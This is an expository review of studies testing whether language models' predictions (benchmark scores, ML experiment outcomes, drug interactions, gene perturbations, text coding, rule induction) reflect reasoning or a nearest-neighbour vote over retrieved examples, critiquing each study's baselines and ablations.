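Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, compared GPT-5 with a kNN predictor, but the comparison isn't matched because the two had different information. The task was to predict how well two earlier models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, had scored on various benchmarks. GPT-5 was given only a description of each benchmark and how it was run, with the name removed. The kNN predictor used embeddings of the descriptions and the known scores on other benchmarks.

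On results from 2025, GPT-5 missed by an average of 14.8 points out of 100 and kNN by 21.2. Always predicting the average score gave an error of 23.0. kNN therefore gained little from benchmarks with similar descriptions, perhaps because benchmarks on similar subjects can differ in difficulty. GPT-5 had no retrieved scores, so its lead is not evidence that it reasons about retrieved examples. The lead must come from prior knowledge or from information in the descriptions.

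GPT-5 did use at least one relevant rule, that a random guess is less likely to be right when there are more options. Park and colleagues took 50 descriptions of multiple-choice or classification tasks and changed only the number of possible answers, from two up to 20. As the number rose, the predicted score tended to fall in every case, by 15.6 points on average. The researchers didn't measure whether real scores would fall by as much. In many of its worst errors, GPT-5 had relied too heavily on the score expected from guessing.

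kNN can also look far better than a language model when the model is not given the past records. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted the validation score that a machine-learning program would print, counting a prediction as correct if it was within 5%. Copying the score of the most similar past program was right 55.6% of the time, compared with 18.6% for the best prompted model, a version of DeepSeek with no past records.

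Most of kNN's advantage came from information about which scores are typical for each task, since a rule that used only a program's task scored 55.2%. The advantage is therefore not evidence of a better understanding of the programs. When Ko and colleagues trained a small language model on nearly 500,000 past programs from the same tasks, it reached 78.1%.

### How much written reasoning helps

If a model's advantage comes from working through the evidence, more written reasoning should usually increase it. Wang and colleagues tested this on the small OLMo3 model by varying Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort. Without records, the rank correlation of Claude's predictions was only 0.04 higher at the highest setting than at the lowest. Adding records at the lowest setting raised the correlation from 0.609 to 0.892, and using a high setting with records raised it only slightly more, to about 0.90.

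kNN scored 0.78 in the same environment, better than Claude without records at any level of effort. Wang and colleagues also tried 12 other language models. All of them improved when they had records, but the weakest, Mistral-Large-3, still reached only 0.64. Beating kNN therefore depended on which model read the records, as well as on having them.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, found a larger benefit from reasoning. They had three language models propose changes to solutions for eight machine-learning competitions, then ran the changes and kept 269 with usable results. For half of the ideas, they told the models to propose something plausible that would make the score worse, so that the results would include both successes and failures. The predictors received the current program, its score, the idea and the exact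 code change, but no records of earlier experiments.

The main measure was R², here the square of the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual changes. For Claude Opus 5.5, it rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each gained 0.10, reaching 0.41 and 0.38. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, didn't clearly improve. Only GPT-6 Astra's increase was clearly above zero, though Opus 5.5's nearly was.

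Bansal and colleagues preferred R² to a rank correlation because R² reflects how much better one idea is than another. Under a simple statistical model, a predictor's top-ranked idea achieves on average √R² of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured from the average idea. For Opus 5.5, more reasoning would raise that share from 59% to 70%.

Taking the square root of R² turns these percentages into correlations, which makes the two studies easier to compare. The correlation for Opus 5.5 rises from 0.59 to 0.70, an increase of 0.11, compared with 0.04 for Opus 5 in the other study. The remaining difference could be partly chance, since the OLMo3 test had only 160 changes. The models also differ, and reasoning seems to help stronger models more.

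The type of problem may matter too. A predictor can often work out what a code change will do by reading the program, and removing the code change lowered R² for the three strongest models in the competition study. The effect of a new training recipe may depend more on facts that nobody can derive from a description, such as how a particular small model responds to a different optimiser. Past records supply some of those facts, which would explain why they helped Opus 5 so much more than extra reasoning did.

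Other forecasting studies also found modest benefits from extra reasoning or tool use. In the study by Park and colleagues, setting GPT-5's reasoning to the minimum raised its average error only from 14.8 to 15.5 points, still far below kNN's 21.2. Zhao and colleagues let two models work for up to 20 turns with files and a programming tool. This improved Claude Opus 5's skill score by 0.09 on runs that trained an existing model further, but did not improve GPT-5.6 Sol's. By contrast, putting three related runs in the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39%.

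Models can also predict results correctly from prior knowledge, without much visible work. Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether part of the network stopped learning after step 150. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 saw only an earlier part of the training. From a description of the change, they correctly predicted which model would end up better in all 36 pairs. But every pair tested the same change under different settings or random starts, so they could have gotten all 36 right from one correct belief about that change.

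None of these studies varied both reasoning effort and past records on the competition ideas. If reasoning still improved those forecasts with relevant records in the prompt, it would be adding something the records do not provide. If the benefit disappeared, as it nearly did for OLMo3, reasoning may mainly compensate for missing evidence.

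## Biomedical predictions presented as reasoning

Two biomedical papers from 2026 address whether a model reasons or only takes a vote among its neighbours. Riyazat and colleagues argue that MARD, their drug-interaction model, is not just a nearest-neighbour (kNN) predictor. In *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues found that language models could give convincing biological explanations for predictions barely better than chance. They then ran a vote over the evidence they had given the models.

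### Five labelled pairs in each prompt

MARD is a model with seven billion weights that predicts how one drug affects another. It must predict the family of the interaction (one of seven, such as a change in how fast the body breaks a drug down), the subtype (one of 147) and the direction, meaning which drug acts on which. The correct answers come from DrugBank, a database with about 1.45 million labelled drug pairs.

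Voriconazole, an antifungal, blocks CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks down the cancer drug axitinib, so taking both raises axitinib levels in the body. For this pair, MARD's prompt lists each drug's known enzymes and targets, four measures of how similar the two drugs are, and five similar drug pairs with their labels. All five pairs combine voriconazole with another cancer drug of axitinib's type and have the correct family and subtype, so a vote among them would unanimously give the correct answer.

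Riyazat and colleagues tested how much MARD depends on these neighbours by deleting them from the prompts for 5,000 test pairs. Macro-F1 on the seven families fell from 0.533 to 0.178, slightly above the 0.14 expected from random guessing. Without neighbours, MARD put 42.5% of the pairs in the drug-metabolism family, although only 14.3% belonged there.

The drop shows that MARD relies on the neighbours, but it probably overstates how much information they add. MARD was trained on prompts that included neighbours, so prompts without them were unfamiliar. A logistic regression that used the drugs' chemical structures and no neighbours scored 0.425 on a similar test. Training a second version of MARD without neighbours would have been a fairer test, but the researchers don't report one.

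The MARD paper also reports no result for a vote among the same five neighbours, although it compares MARD with 32 other systems. The closest available figure comes from a sample of 2,000, in which the most similar pair shared the query's mechanism 47.0% of the time. In a different sample, MARD named the right family 52.2% of the time. If "mechanism" means family here, copying a single neighbour would come within about five points of MARD, and a vote among five might come closer.

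### The arguments that MARD is not a vote

Riyazat and colleagues argue that five neighbours cannot identify one of 147 subtypes, whereas MARD gets the subtype right 81% to 89% of the time when it has the right family. But each neighbour comes with a subtype, so a vote can return any subtype among the five. Two of the seven families have only one subtype, so getting either of those families right guarantees the right subtype. MARD's F1 is zero on the 127 subtypes with fewer than 50 training pairs, which would also be the hardest subtypes for a vote.

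Their argument from direction is that the prompt lists the drugs in each neighbouring pair in a fixed order, so copying a label would often give the wrong direction. MARD was right on 90.9% of the pairs in which each drug affects the other. However, the label for those pairs is the same in either order, so a vote could copy it safely. Where only one drug acts on the other, MARD was right 70.9% of the time. A vote could handle these pairs too, because the retrieval formula already matches up the drugs. For a query with drugs a and b and a neighbour with drugs x and y, the similarity is

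max( s(a, x) · s(b, y), s(a, y) · s(b, x) )

where s measures how alike two drugs are. If the second product is larger, a program can simply reverse the neighbour's direction before counting its vote.

MARD also cites evidence for its answers, which kNN can't do. Only 23 of its 73,509 citations referred to something missing from the prompt. The citations help a pharmacist check the answer, but they are weak evidence of how MARD chose the label, because a program could choose the label by vote and then list relevant facts from the prompt.

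Riyazat and colleagues consider their strongest argument to be that MARD's written steps and final answer disagree in 34% to 56% of cases. They reason that a justification invented after the fact would agree with the answer. They also found that switching to the family favoured by the steps, under certain conditions, raised macro-F1 by 1.4 to 1.9 points.

The paper's error analysis undermines this argument. On the main test set, the final answer was right but the steps were wrong for about a quarter of the pairs, while the reverse happened for only 8% to 9%. Training MARD to follow its steps lowered macro-F1 from 0.527 to 0.515 with one set of training data and to 0.506 with another. Many of MARD's correct answers therefore did not come from its written steps, and the neighbours' labels are an obvious alternative source. In one of the paper's examples of failure, MARD correctly explained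 how voriconazole slows the breakdown of axitinib but then chose the wrong family, although a vote among the five neighbours would have chosen the right one.

Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers changed one fact about a drug, such as whether it blocks CYP3A4. MARD's confidence shifted by an average of 0.21 when the fact was relevant and 0.04 when it was not. A vote over the neighbours' labels would not have changed, so MARD evidently uses the facts about the drugs as well. An ordinary classifier trained on the same facts could also react the same way without working through any steps.

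### Rarely seen drugs

Riyazat and colleagues also point to MARD's accuracy on rare drugs. They sorted test pairs by how often the rarer of the two drugs appeared in the training data. MARD was right on 78.2% of pairs in the rarest tenth and 66.0% in the most common tenth. Conventional classifiers typically scored below 50% in the rarest tenth and above 85% in the most common, as one would expect if they had memorised the common drugs.

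Those percentages for MARD exclude the pairs that the full system declined to answer, about 61% of the total. When MARD answered directly, it still did better on rare drugs, scoring 59.2% on the rarest tenth and 47.6% on the most common tenth. But "rare" here includes drugs with as many as 131 training pairs, enough for a neighbour search to find close matches. A vote over similar pairs doesn't depend on memorising individual drugs either, so it might show the same pattern.

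Tests on new drugs gave mixed results. When no test drug appeared in the training data, MARD's macro-F1 was 7 points below that of a small neural network. On a stricter test, in which no test pair shared both its drugs with the training data, MARD was 11 points ahead.

That lead is less impressive if MARD could retrieve known interactions of the new drugs, which were absent from the neural network's training data. Riyazat and colleagues say it couldn't, because every neighbour came from the training portion of their main random split. But that split divides drug pairs, not drugs, and puts 80% of the pairs in training, so a drug with ten labelled pairs has only about a one-in-ten-million chance of having none there. They report that all their leakage checks passed, but they don't explain how the test drugs could be absent from the training portion. Unless a further filter removed those drugs,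 MARD could retrieve their known interactions.

### Genes that respond to almost anything

Yuan and colleagues studied a different prediction problem, which is whether reducing the activity of one gene in a cell changes the activity of another. Laboratories can measure thousands of genes after each such intervention, or perturbation, but testing every possible one is expensive. Wu, Littman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualizing Biological Perturbation Experiments Through Language*, turned data of this kind into a benchmark called PerturbQA. One of its questions is whether reducing the activity of the gene ABCE1 in K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line, would change the activity of GABARAP.

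The K562 data include 1,564 perturbations available as evidence and 267 others reserved for testing. Wu and colleagues also designed a prompt called SUMMER, which gives a language model the results of related experiments, summaries of both genes and a series of guiding questions.

A predictor can score well on this benchmark without considering the perturbation, because some genes respond to almost any perturbation and others to almost none. Yuan and colleagues built a baseline that exploits this. For each gene, it calculates the share of known perturbations that changed the gene's activity and uses that share as its prediction for every new perturbation.

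Suppose gene A changes in nine of ten test perturbations and gene B in one of ten, and the baseline predicts 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B every time. AUROC compares each of the 10 cases where a gene changed with each of the 10 where it didn't. The baseline ranks 81 of these 100 pairs correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.90. Yet its predictions don't distinguish the perturbations that change A or B from those that don't.

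On K562, this gene-frequency baseline had an AUROC of 0.954. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.511 with the SUMMER prompt, about the same as guessing.

Scoring within each gene removes the shortcut. Yuan and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for every gene that changed in some test perturbations and not in others, then averaged the results. The baseline gives a gene the same score for every perturbation, so it scores exactly 0.5. Related scoring was used earlier in PerturbQA's original evaluation, which, according to *SynthPert* (2025), calculated a separate AUROC for each gene when testing predictions of whether its activity goes up or down.

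The per-gene score is very rough for any one gene, because the K562 test set has fewer than six questions per gene on average. A predictor could also score above 0.5 by identifying which perturbations disrupt many genes, without predicting which genes they affect.

All the prompted models did poorly on this measure. Their per-gene scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.49 across SUMMER on K562 and a similar prompt on data from drug-treated melanoma cells. The scores fell below 0.5 because Yuan and colleagues multiplied each one by the share of questions the model answered. Without that penalty, the scores are between 0.50 and 0.55, so the models were close to chance at telling perturbations apart.

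Plausible explanations may have led the models to answer "yes" too often. On the melanoma data, 29% of the correct answers were "yes", but Mistral-7B answered "yes" 92% of the time. A model can nearly always find some biological route from a drug to a gene, whether or not the gene responds in a particular cell.

### A vote over the reorganised evidence

Yuan and colleagues thought the models needed to see the effects of similar perturbations on the same gene. Their method, CORE, uses a large database of biological relationships to measure how similar two perturbations are. It then separates the known perturbations into those that changed the gene and those that did not.

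They used this evidence in two ways. The first was a weighted vote with no language model, in which each known perturbation's weight is the square root of its similarity to the new one. If V₊ is the total weight of the perturbations that changed the gene and V₋ is the total for the rest, the score is

V₊ / (V₊ + V₋)

The final score is the average of this number and a similar one based on genes that respond in similar ways.

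The second was a prompt for a language model, with up to three examples from each side, the vote totals, the final score and chains of known relationships linking the perturbation to the gene. The prompt therefore included the vote's answer, along with an instruction to keep the vote's ranking unless the evidence gave a clear reason to change it.

The table shows the AUROC scores for Qwen3.5-9B and the two baselines.

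| Predictor | K562, overall | K562, per gene | Melanoma, overall | Melanoma, per gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene frequency | 0.954 | 0.500 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, standard prompt | 0.511 | 0.485 | 0.742 | 0.465 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, CORE prompt | 0.816 | 0.607 | 0.935 | 0.545 |
| CORE vote, no language model | 0.956 | 0.711 | 0.989 | 0.574 |

The new prompt greatly improved Qwen's scores, but the vote did better on all four measures. Unanswered questions explain only part of the difference. Without the penalty for them, Qwen would score about 0.85 overall and 0.63 per gene on K562. Qwen could have matched the vote by repeating the number in its prompt, so its changes to that number must have made its predictions worse on average.

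No other language model beat the vote's AUROC on either dataset. Of these models, only GPT-5.4 mini beat the vote on per-gene average precision, scoring 0.731 against 0.713 on the melanoma data. Average precision depends more heavily than AUROC on whether the top-ranked cases are correct. With the CORE prompt, three of the five language models tested on K562 also had higher per-gene accuracy than the vote. But their per-gene F1 was very low, which suggests that those accuracy averages include many genes that never changed, for which "no" is always right.

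In one of the paper's examples, the vote's answer overrides the model's explanation. The question was whether gemfibrozil, a drug that lowers blood fats, changes the activity of the gene GADD45B in melanoma cells. With the standard prompt, Qwen wrongly answered "yes", citing gemfibrozil's resemblance to oleic acid, which does change the gene's activity.

In the new prompt, oleic acid had a weight of 0.382, compared with a total of 3.346 for the drugs that had not changed the gene, and the vote's final score was 0.095. Qwen again wrote that gemfibrozil was closer to oleic acid than to those drugs. This time it gave a probability of 0.095, the same as the vote's score, and correctly answered "no".

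It isn't clear how much the contrast between the two groups helped, though Yuan and colleagues attribute the improvement to it. The standard prompt had already listed ten drugs tested on GADD45B, four that changed it and six that did not, so a plain vote over those ten would have been right. Besides the contrast, the new prompt added better measures of similarity and the vote's own score, and they report no version that leaves the score out.

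The vote shows that the evidence alone can account for the whole gain between the two prompts, so the gain doesn't establish that Qwen reasons well once it has the right examples. An unmatched baseline can mislead in the same way. Yuan and colleagues compared Qwen with STATE and PerturbDiff, two specialised models of cell responses, and presented the result as support for language-model reasoning. On K562, Qwen's per-gene score was 0.607, against 0.504 for STATE and 0.495 for PerturbDiff. That comparison left out the vote, which a ladder of baselines would have included and which scored 0.711 with the evidence that Qwen received.

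### What a language model can still add

Yuan and colleagues accept that the vote is often enough for prediction on K562. They see the model's main value as interpreting and explaining the evidence, particularly when the retrieved cases conflict.

The best example involves mitoxantrone, a cancer drug, and the gene GADD45A. The known cases were almost evenly divided, with a total weight of 0.996 for a change and 1.064 against. The database listed the drug as increasing the gene's activity, and Qwen relied on that entry to answer "yes" correctly. The vote doesn't use such links, so the model added information here, although what it did was closer to looking up a fact than working one out.

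Other examples are less convincing. In one that Yuan and colleagues present as a success for the model, Qwen's probability of 0.918 is just the average of the two numbers behind the vote's score. In another, the vote's score of 0.409 favoured "no", but Qwen answered "yes" with complete certainty and was wrong. Yuan and colleagues also count 5,451 errors that Qwen made with the standard prompt and corrected with the new one. That count doesn't show whether Qwen ever improved on the vote, because the vote might have corrected the same errors.

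A language model may be more useful for choosing the neighbours than for interpreting them. Fawkes, Hodgson and Hartford (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation...*, predicted the effect of disabling a gene by averaging the known effects of disabling related genes. They took the related genes from existing biological databases. This average beat every specialised method they tested except TxPert. For about 60% of genes, it was nearly as accurate as using half of the cells from an experiment to predict the average of the other half, which left little room for a better model to improve.

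One of the methods it beat, LangPert, asks a language model to name the related genes and then averages their effects. Between 30% and 50% of the genes the model chose also appeared in the databases' lists. When Fawkes and colleagues kept only those shared genes, the predictions were just as good, so the model's other choices contributed little or nothing.

They then trained a language model to edit the databases' lists, rewarding it when its changes improved the predictions. With the edited lists, the average performed about as well as TxPert, and the improvement extended to genes outside the training data. The language model did contribute to this gain, but in the five-part division of the gap it counts as better similarity, because the final prediction is still an average of the neighbours.

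Similarity may also be the wrong basis for prediction when there are few past experiments. *MechPert* (2026) reports that when data were scarce, asking language models which genes regulate each other improved predictions by a relative 10.5% over similarity-based methods. A gene's regulators may be well documented even when no similar gene has been tested, so a model could do better in such cases by recalling published findings.

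## Experiments that change the labels, names or evidence

The best evidence about how MARD predicts drug interactions came from changing one fact about a drug and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. When the retrieved examples, the details of the case and the model's prior knowledge all favour the same answer, a score can't separate their effects, but changing one of them can.

Suppose the lender swaps the labels on the eight borrowers, so that "repaid" becomes "defaulted" and vice versa, and changes nothing else. A nearest-neighbour vote reverses every prediction, while a model that ignores the examples reverses none. The share of a model's predictions that reverse shows how much the model depends on the labels.

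However, this relabelling test can't show how the model uses the labels. Logistic regression fitted to the eight borrowers would also reverse its predictions, and so would a careful reasoner who accepted the new labels and worked out a rule from them.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies the same idea to explanations of language models' behaviour. Such explanations are often compelling but partly wrong, so the paper tests them by editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour then occurs. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether a model misstated the function's range.

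### Definitions attached to the wrong labels

Political scientists code texts with a codebook, which gives a written definition for each category. To test whether language models apply these definitions, Mishra and colleagues attached each one to a different label. For example, the definition of a march might appear under "rally", so a model that follows the codebook should label a march "rally". Mistral-7B coded 1,000 texts from each of the three datasets under ten such rearrangements, with no examples in the prompt. The table gives its answers as average percentages.

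| Texts | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label | Gave no valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest reports | 10.75 | 55.80 | 32.35 | 1.10 |
| Political violence | 12.87 | 20.93 | 65.34 | 0.86 |
| Party manifestos | 3.24 | 30.25 | 57.94 | 8.57 |

On protest reports, Mistral kept the original label five times as often as it followed the moved definition. It followed the moved definition slightly less often than random choice among the eight labels would have, which is 12.5% of the time. On the other two datasets, the definitions did affect the model's answers, but most answers matched neither the original scheme nor the moved one.

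Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times the size, did somewhat better in a smaller test with one rearrangement and 200 texts per dataset. It followed the moved definitions for 24.5% of the protest reports, 24.5% of the violence reports and none of the manifesto sentences.

Training on human-coded texts made Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B more accurate with the normal codebook but hardly any better at applying a changed one. In the rearrangement test, training raised agreement with the original labels by 5 to 29 points, depending on the model and dataset, while agreement with the moved definitions changed by between −4 and +2 points. If a research team trained a model on old codings and then revised the codebook, the model could therefore keep applying the old categories.

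### Neighbours' labels against the written rule

Retrieved examples improved accuracy far more than definitions did. The table shows weighted F1 on the two test sets where the gains were large. The kNN vote uses the same examples as the language models.

| Predictor | Party manifestos | Political violence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, definitions only | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B, definitions and examples | 0.55 | 0.77 |
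| Llama-3.3-70B, definitions only | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, definitions and examples | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| kNN vote | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Across the development and test sets, the vote recovers 74% to 93% of what Mistral gained from the examples. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the neighbours' labels provide much of the predictive signal. But the percentage depends on how well the model does without examples. Llama-3.3-70B's score without examples was closer to the vote's score, so the same calculation on the test sets gives only 35% for manifestos and 55% for political violence.

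Even a figure of 93% shows only that the neighbours' labels could have produced most of the gain on their own. To find out whether the models used those labels, the researchers kept the retrieved texts fixed and swapped two of the labels: "welfare" with "environmentalism" in the manifestos, "protest" with "rally" in the protest reports, and "assassination" with "terrorism" in the violence reports. They then took the texts to which a model had previously given one of the two labels and counted how often it switched to the other, as a vote among the neighbours would do every time.

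| Model and prompt | Party manifestos | Protest reports | Political violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, examples only | 45% | 64% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B, examples and definitions | 26% | 44% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, examples only | 71% | 69% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, examples and definitions | 9% | 20% | 79% |

The labels on the examples clearly influenced both models, though neither behaved exactly like a vote. On manifestos, correct definitions nearly stopped Llama from switching, but they made little difference on violence reports. One possible reason is that the labels of the retrieved violence reports agreed more, with an average consensus of 76% compared with 53% for manifestos. Telling assassination from terrorism may also be harder than telling welfare from environmental policy in a sentence, since it depends partly on the codebook's conventions.

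When the definitions and the examples conflicted completely, Mistral followed the examples. The researchers moved every definition to a new label but left the original labels on the examples, and Mistral's F1 under the new scheme was only 0.02 to 0.03. Relabelling the same examples to match the moved definitions raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70. Mistral could therefore use the new scheme when the examples illustrated it, but almost never applied the written definitions when the examples contradicted them.

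The category names also contributed to the conflict. In a version that swapped only two definitions, replacing the familiar names with neutral identifiers raised Mistral's F1 under the new scheme from 0.22 to 0.48 on protest reports, but only from 0.37 to 0.40 on violence reports.

The Welsh party Plaid Cymru wrote in a manifesto that everyone should benefit as the economy improves. Human coders classed this sentence as market regulation. The eight retrieved sentences had six different labels, and the correct one appeared once, in fourth place. Mistral answered "economic growth", the label of the nearest sentence. The model may have copied that label or reacted to the word "economy". Mishra and colleagues caution that agreement with one scheme does not show what caused an answer.

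### Random labels and reversed labels

Min and colleagues found in 2022 that giving the examples random labels reduced accuracy only slightly, as Krishna Kumar (2025) recounts in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*. This suggested that correct labels matter little, and that examples mainly show a model what kind of text to expect, which labels exist and how to format an answer. In 2023, Wei and colleagues reversed the labels instead, marking positive reviews as negative and vice versa. Only very large models could eventually follow the reversed labels.

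These results are compatible because random labels contain no alternative rule, while reversed labels consistently support a different answer. A model that already recognises praise therefore loses little by ignoring random labels.

*MatheMagic* (2025) compares consistent and incoherent examples of altered arithmetic. Qwen2.5-14B used ordinary arithmetic in 14.5% of its answers after 64 examples that consistently followed a changed rule, and in 44.5% when the examples were incoherent. Models therefore don't simply treat surprising examples as mistakes.

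Krishna Kumar repeated the reversal on eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B classified 90% of the SST-2 film reviews correctly with no examples. With eight reversed examples, it gave the reversed label on 53% of reviews and the true label on 47%. The examples had removed most of its usual behaviour but had not replaced it with the opposite rule. One reversed example had lowered sentiment accuracy by only 5 to 10 points, so more than eight might have shifted it further.

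The paper's main measure makes the result look more absolute than it is. Its "semantic override rate" counts predictions that match both the true label and the reversed one. No prediction can match both in a two-label task, so the rate would be exactly zero for any model.

*MatheMagic* also found that most models did better with a written rule and no examples than with 512 examples and no rule. The result for the political texts was the opposite. A model can apply an arithmetic rule by calculation, while a definition of terrorism requires judgement and competes with everything the model associates with the word. Whether a model follows a stated rule may therefore depend heavily on the kind of rule.

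### Learning from numbers and recalling facts

Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, separated the use of examples from recall in predictions of numbers. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B up to 100 examples from data on used-car prices, medical insurance costs and Indian students' chances of admission to graduate school. The models had to reply with a single number. The prompts came in four versions:

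- The named version gave the real names of the features and the outcome, such as mileage and price.
- The anonymised version kept the same numbers but called them "Feature 1", "Output" and so on.
- The randomised version kept the real names but replaced the outcomes in the examples with random numbers.
- The version without examples gave the real names, plus the average outcome and its standard deviation.

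Random outcomes produced the worst predictions, and they did more harm as the number of examples increased. The models must therefore have been using how features were paired with outcomes, contrary to the broad reading of the 2022 result. Nafar and colleagues suggest that the tasks in that study were so familiar that the models' stored knowledge hid any learning from the examples.

The models still predicted better with anonymised prompts than with prompts that had no examples, so they could learn from numbers alone. Real names improved predictions further, especially with only ten examples, but with 100 examples the named and anonymised versions performed about equally well. Real but unrelated names, such as "married" in place of "smoker", gave results that matched those of the anonymised version, so the benefit came from knowing what the numbers meant rather than from seeing familiar words.

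To measure this benefit for a single prediction, they calculated how much of the anonymised version's error disappeared when the names were present:

(|ŷ_anon − y| − |ŷ_named − y|) / |ŷ_anon − y| × 100

Here y is the true value, and ŷ_anon and ŷ_named are the predictions without and with names. If a car sold for 20,000 and the model predicted 26,000 without names and 23,000 with them, adding the names reduced the error by 50%. The median reduction was close to zero for the admissions data, which the models probably knew little about.

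This design separates the parts of the gap due to stored knowledge and to learning from examples, which a single score would combine. With ten examples, the named prompts generally beat both ridge regression and a random forest, but with 100 all the methods performed about equally well. The design doesn't identify the method of learning, because the anonymised results could come from fitting a line or from averaging similar cases. Anonymising also can't completely rule out recall if a model has seen the same numbers in training.

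### Predicting a case without stating the rule

One might expect a model that works out a rule from its examples to be able to state it. *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with invented rules for changing lists of numbers. One rule replaces the first two numbers with the sum of the second and third, so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. After five examples, a model had to either state the rule or apply it to a new list.

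With lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated the rule correctly 41% of the time but transformed a new list correctly 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 44% and 79%. Asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning did not help overall and often lowered its accuracy on new lists.

The researchers then varied how close the examples were to the query. They defined the distance between two lists as the largest difference between numbers in the same position:

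d(x, z) = maxₖ |xₖ − zₖ|

Given five examples and lists of five numbers, GPT-4o was right 84% of the time when every example was within a distance of one of the query. Its accuracy was 66% with random examples and 49% when every number in every example differed from the query's by more than one. The researchers conclude that language models reason poorly from rules but well from neighbouring examples.

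"Reasoning from neighbours" here involves more than a kNN predictor does, and is closer to local regression than to a vote. Suppose the input is [3, 4, 7] and the nearest example maps [3, 3, 7] to [10, 10, 7]. Copying that answer would be wrong. The model has to work out that raising the second number by one raises the first two numbers of the answer by one, which is a rule, though it may hold only near that example.

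GPT-4o seemed to use local rules. In one setting, when it answered a query correctly, it also answered correctly on over 90% of the lists within a distance of one of that query. In another setting, it answered correctly on only about half of the lists drawn from the whole range.

Stating a rule may just be harder than applying it. To check this, Li and colleagues altered one example so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about three quarters both at stating the rule and at applying it, which they take as evidence that the two tasks are about equally difficult. The result shows that both tasks depend on the examples, but not that stating a rule is as easy as applying it, since a model could use a rule internally that it fails to describe.

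The examples in such tests may also fit more than one rule. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) ruled this out by checking that their 100 or 200 examples fit only one rule. Each case had seven or eight attributes set to low, medium or high, and a typical rule required at least two of three particular attributes to have certain levels. Four models with 24 to 72 billion weights predicted new cases with 67% to 83% accuracy. When the researchers applied the models' stated rules to the same cases, accuracy was only 50% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually listed nearly every attribute as relevant.

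Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its steps, did not reliably improve the stated rules, but training did. After training, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered the rule 97% of the time, up from 0%, and its prediction accuracy rose from 64% to 98%. A version trained only to state rules recovered 96% of them, but its prediction accuracy fell to 50%. A model can therefore state the right rule and still fail to apply it, so a correct statement does not prove that the rule produced the predictions.

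There is somewhat better evidence that newer models use rules. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested six, including GPT-5.4-mini, in a text game where the weapon needed to defeat a guardian depends on the guardian's class and role. The player has to infer this rule from accounts of earlier quests. Across models and tasks, the quality of the stated rule correlated at 0.54 with a measure of quick success, compared with 0.85 for the seven human participants.

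Zheng and colleagues also varied how many of the necessary accounts GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B received. On several tasks, performance rose until the accounts were just sufficient to determine the rule, and doubling that number brought no further gain, as one would expect if the models were inferring the rule. On one task, however, success peaked when there were too few accounts to determine the rule. Success on this task followed the probability of guessing the right item from those already mentioned, so the models were probably copying.

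These three studies did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at finding and stating rules.

### Shuffling the explanations

Experimenters can also change the written reasoning. Duan, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Biological Reasoning-Informed Regression for Interpretable Regulatory DNA Activity Prediction*, built a system that predicts how strongly a short stretch of DNA switches on genes. A program first lists the DNA's known protein-binding sites and other features. A language model then writes a step-by-step explanation of how active the DNA should be, and a second model takes the list and the explanation as input and outputs a number. The researchers remove the explanation's final line, which states the predicted activity level, before giving the explanation to the second model.

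On 100 test sequences measured in K562 cells, the predictions correlated with the true activity at 0.82. The researchers then shuffled the explanations, so that each sequence kept its own list of features but got another sequence's explanation, and the correlation fell to 0.02. They cite this drop as direct evidence that the explanation is an informative intermediate factor.

The drop shows that the second model used the explanation's content, since shuffling would have changed nothing if it had ignored the text. But the text could contain useful information without being a derivation of the answer. The first model might guess that a sequence is highly active and then write that "strong activators cluster together". The second model could then predict high activity from the word "strong" alone. Replacing each explanation with a single code word for the activity level, then shuffling the code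 words, would produce the same drop.

The training method makes this more plausible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the original explanations after being told the correct activity level and instructed to reach it. The first model learned from those explanations, so it learned to write ones that fit a verdict. Removing the last line doesn't remove hints elsewhere in the text.

The drop is also larger than the gain from adding explanations. A model trained on the list of features alone reached a correlation of 0.69, and adding explanations raised it by about 0.14. The model trained with explanations had learned to rely on them so heavily that it barely used the correct list when the explanation was wrong.

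A stricter test would shuffle explanations only among sequences with the same predicted activity level. If the correlation stayed about the same, it would depend mostly on the activity level the explanations imply. Changing one step in an explanation, such as turning an activator into a repressor, would test whether the prediction changes to match.

### A step that a program can skip

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CARAT*, tested whether a language model reasons about crystal structures or copies answers from its input. Some of their questions require the model to follow a link from one atomic site to a related site and then read the second site's list of neighbouring atoms.

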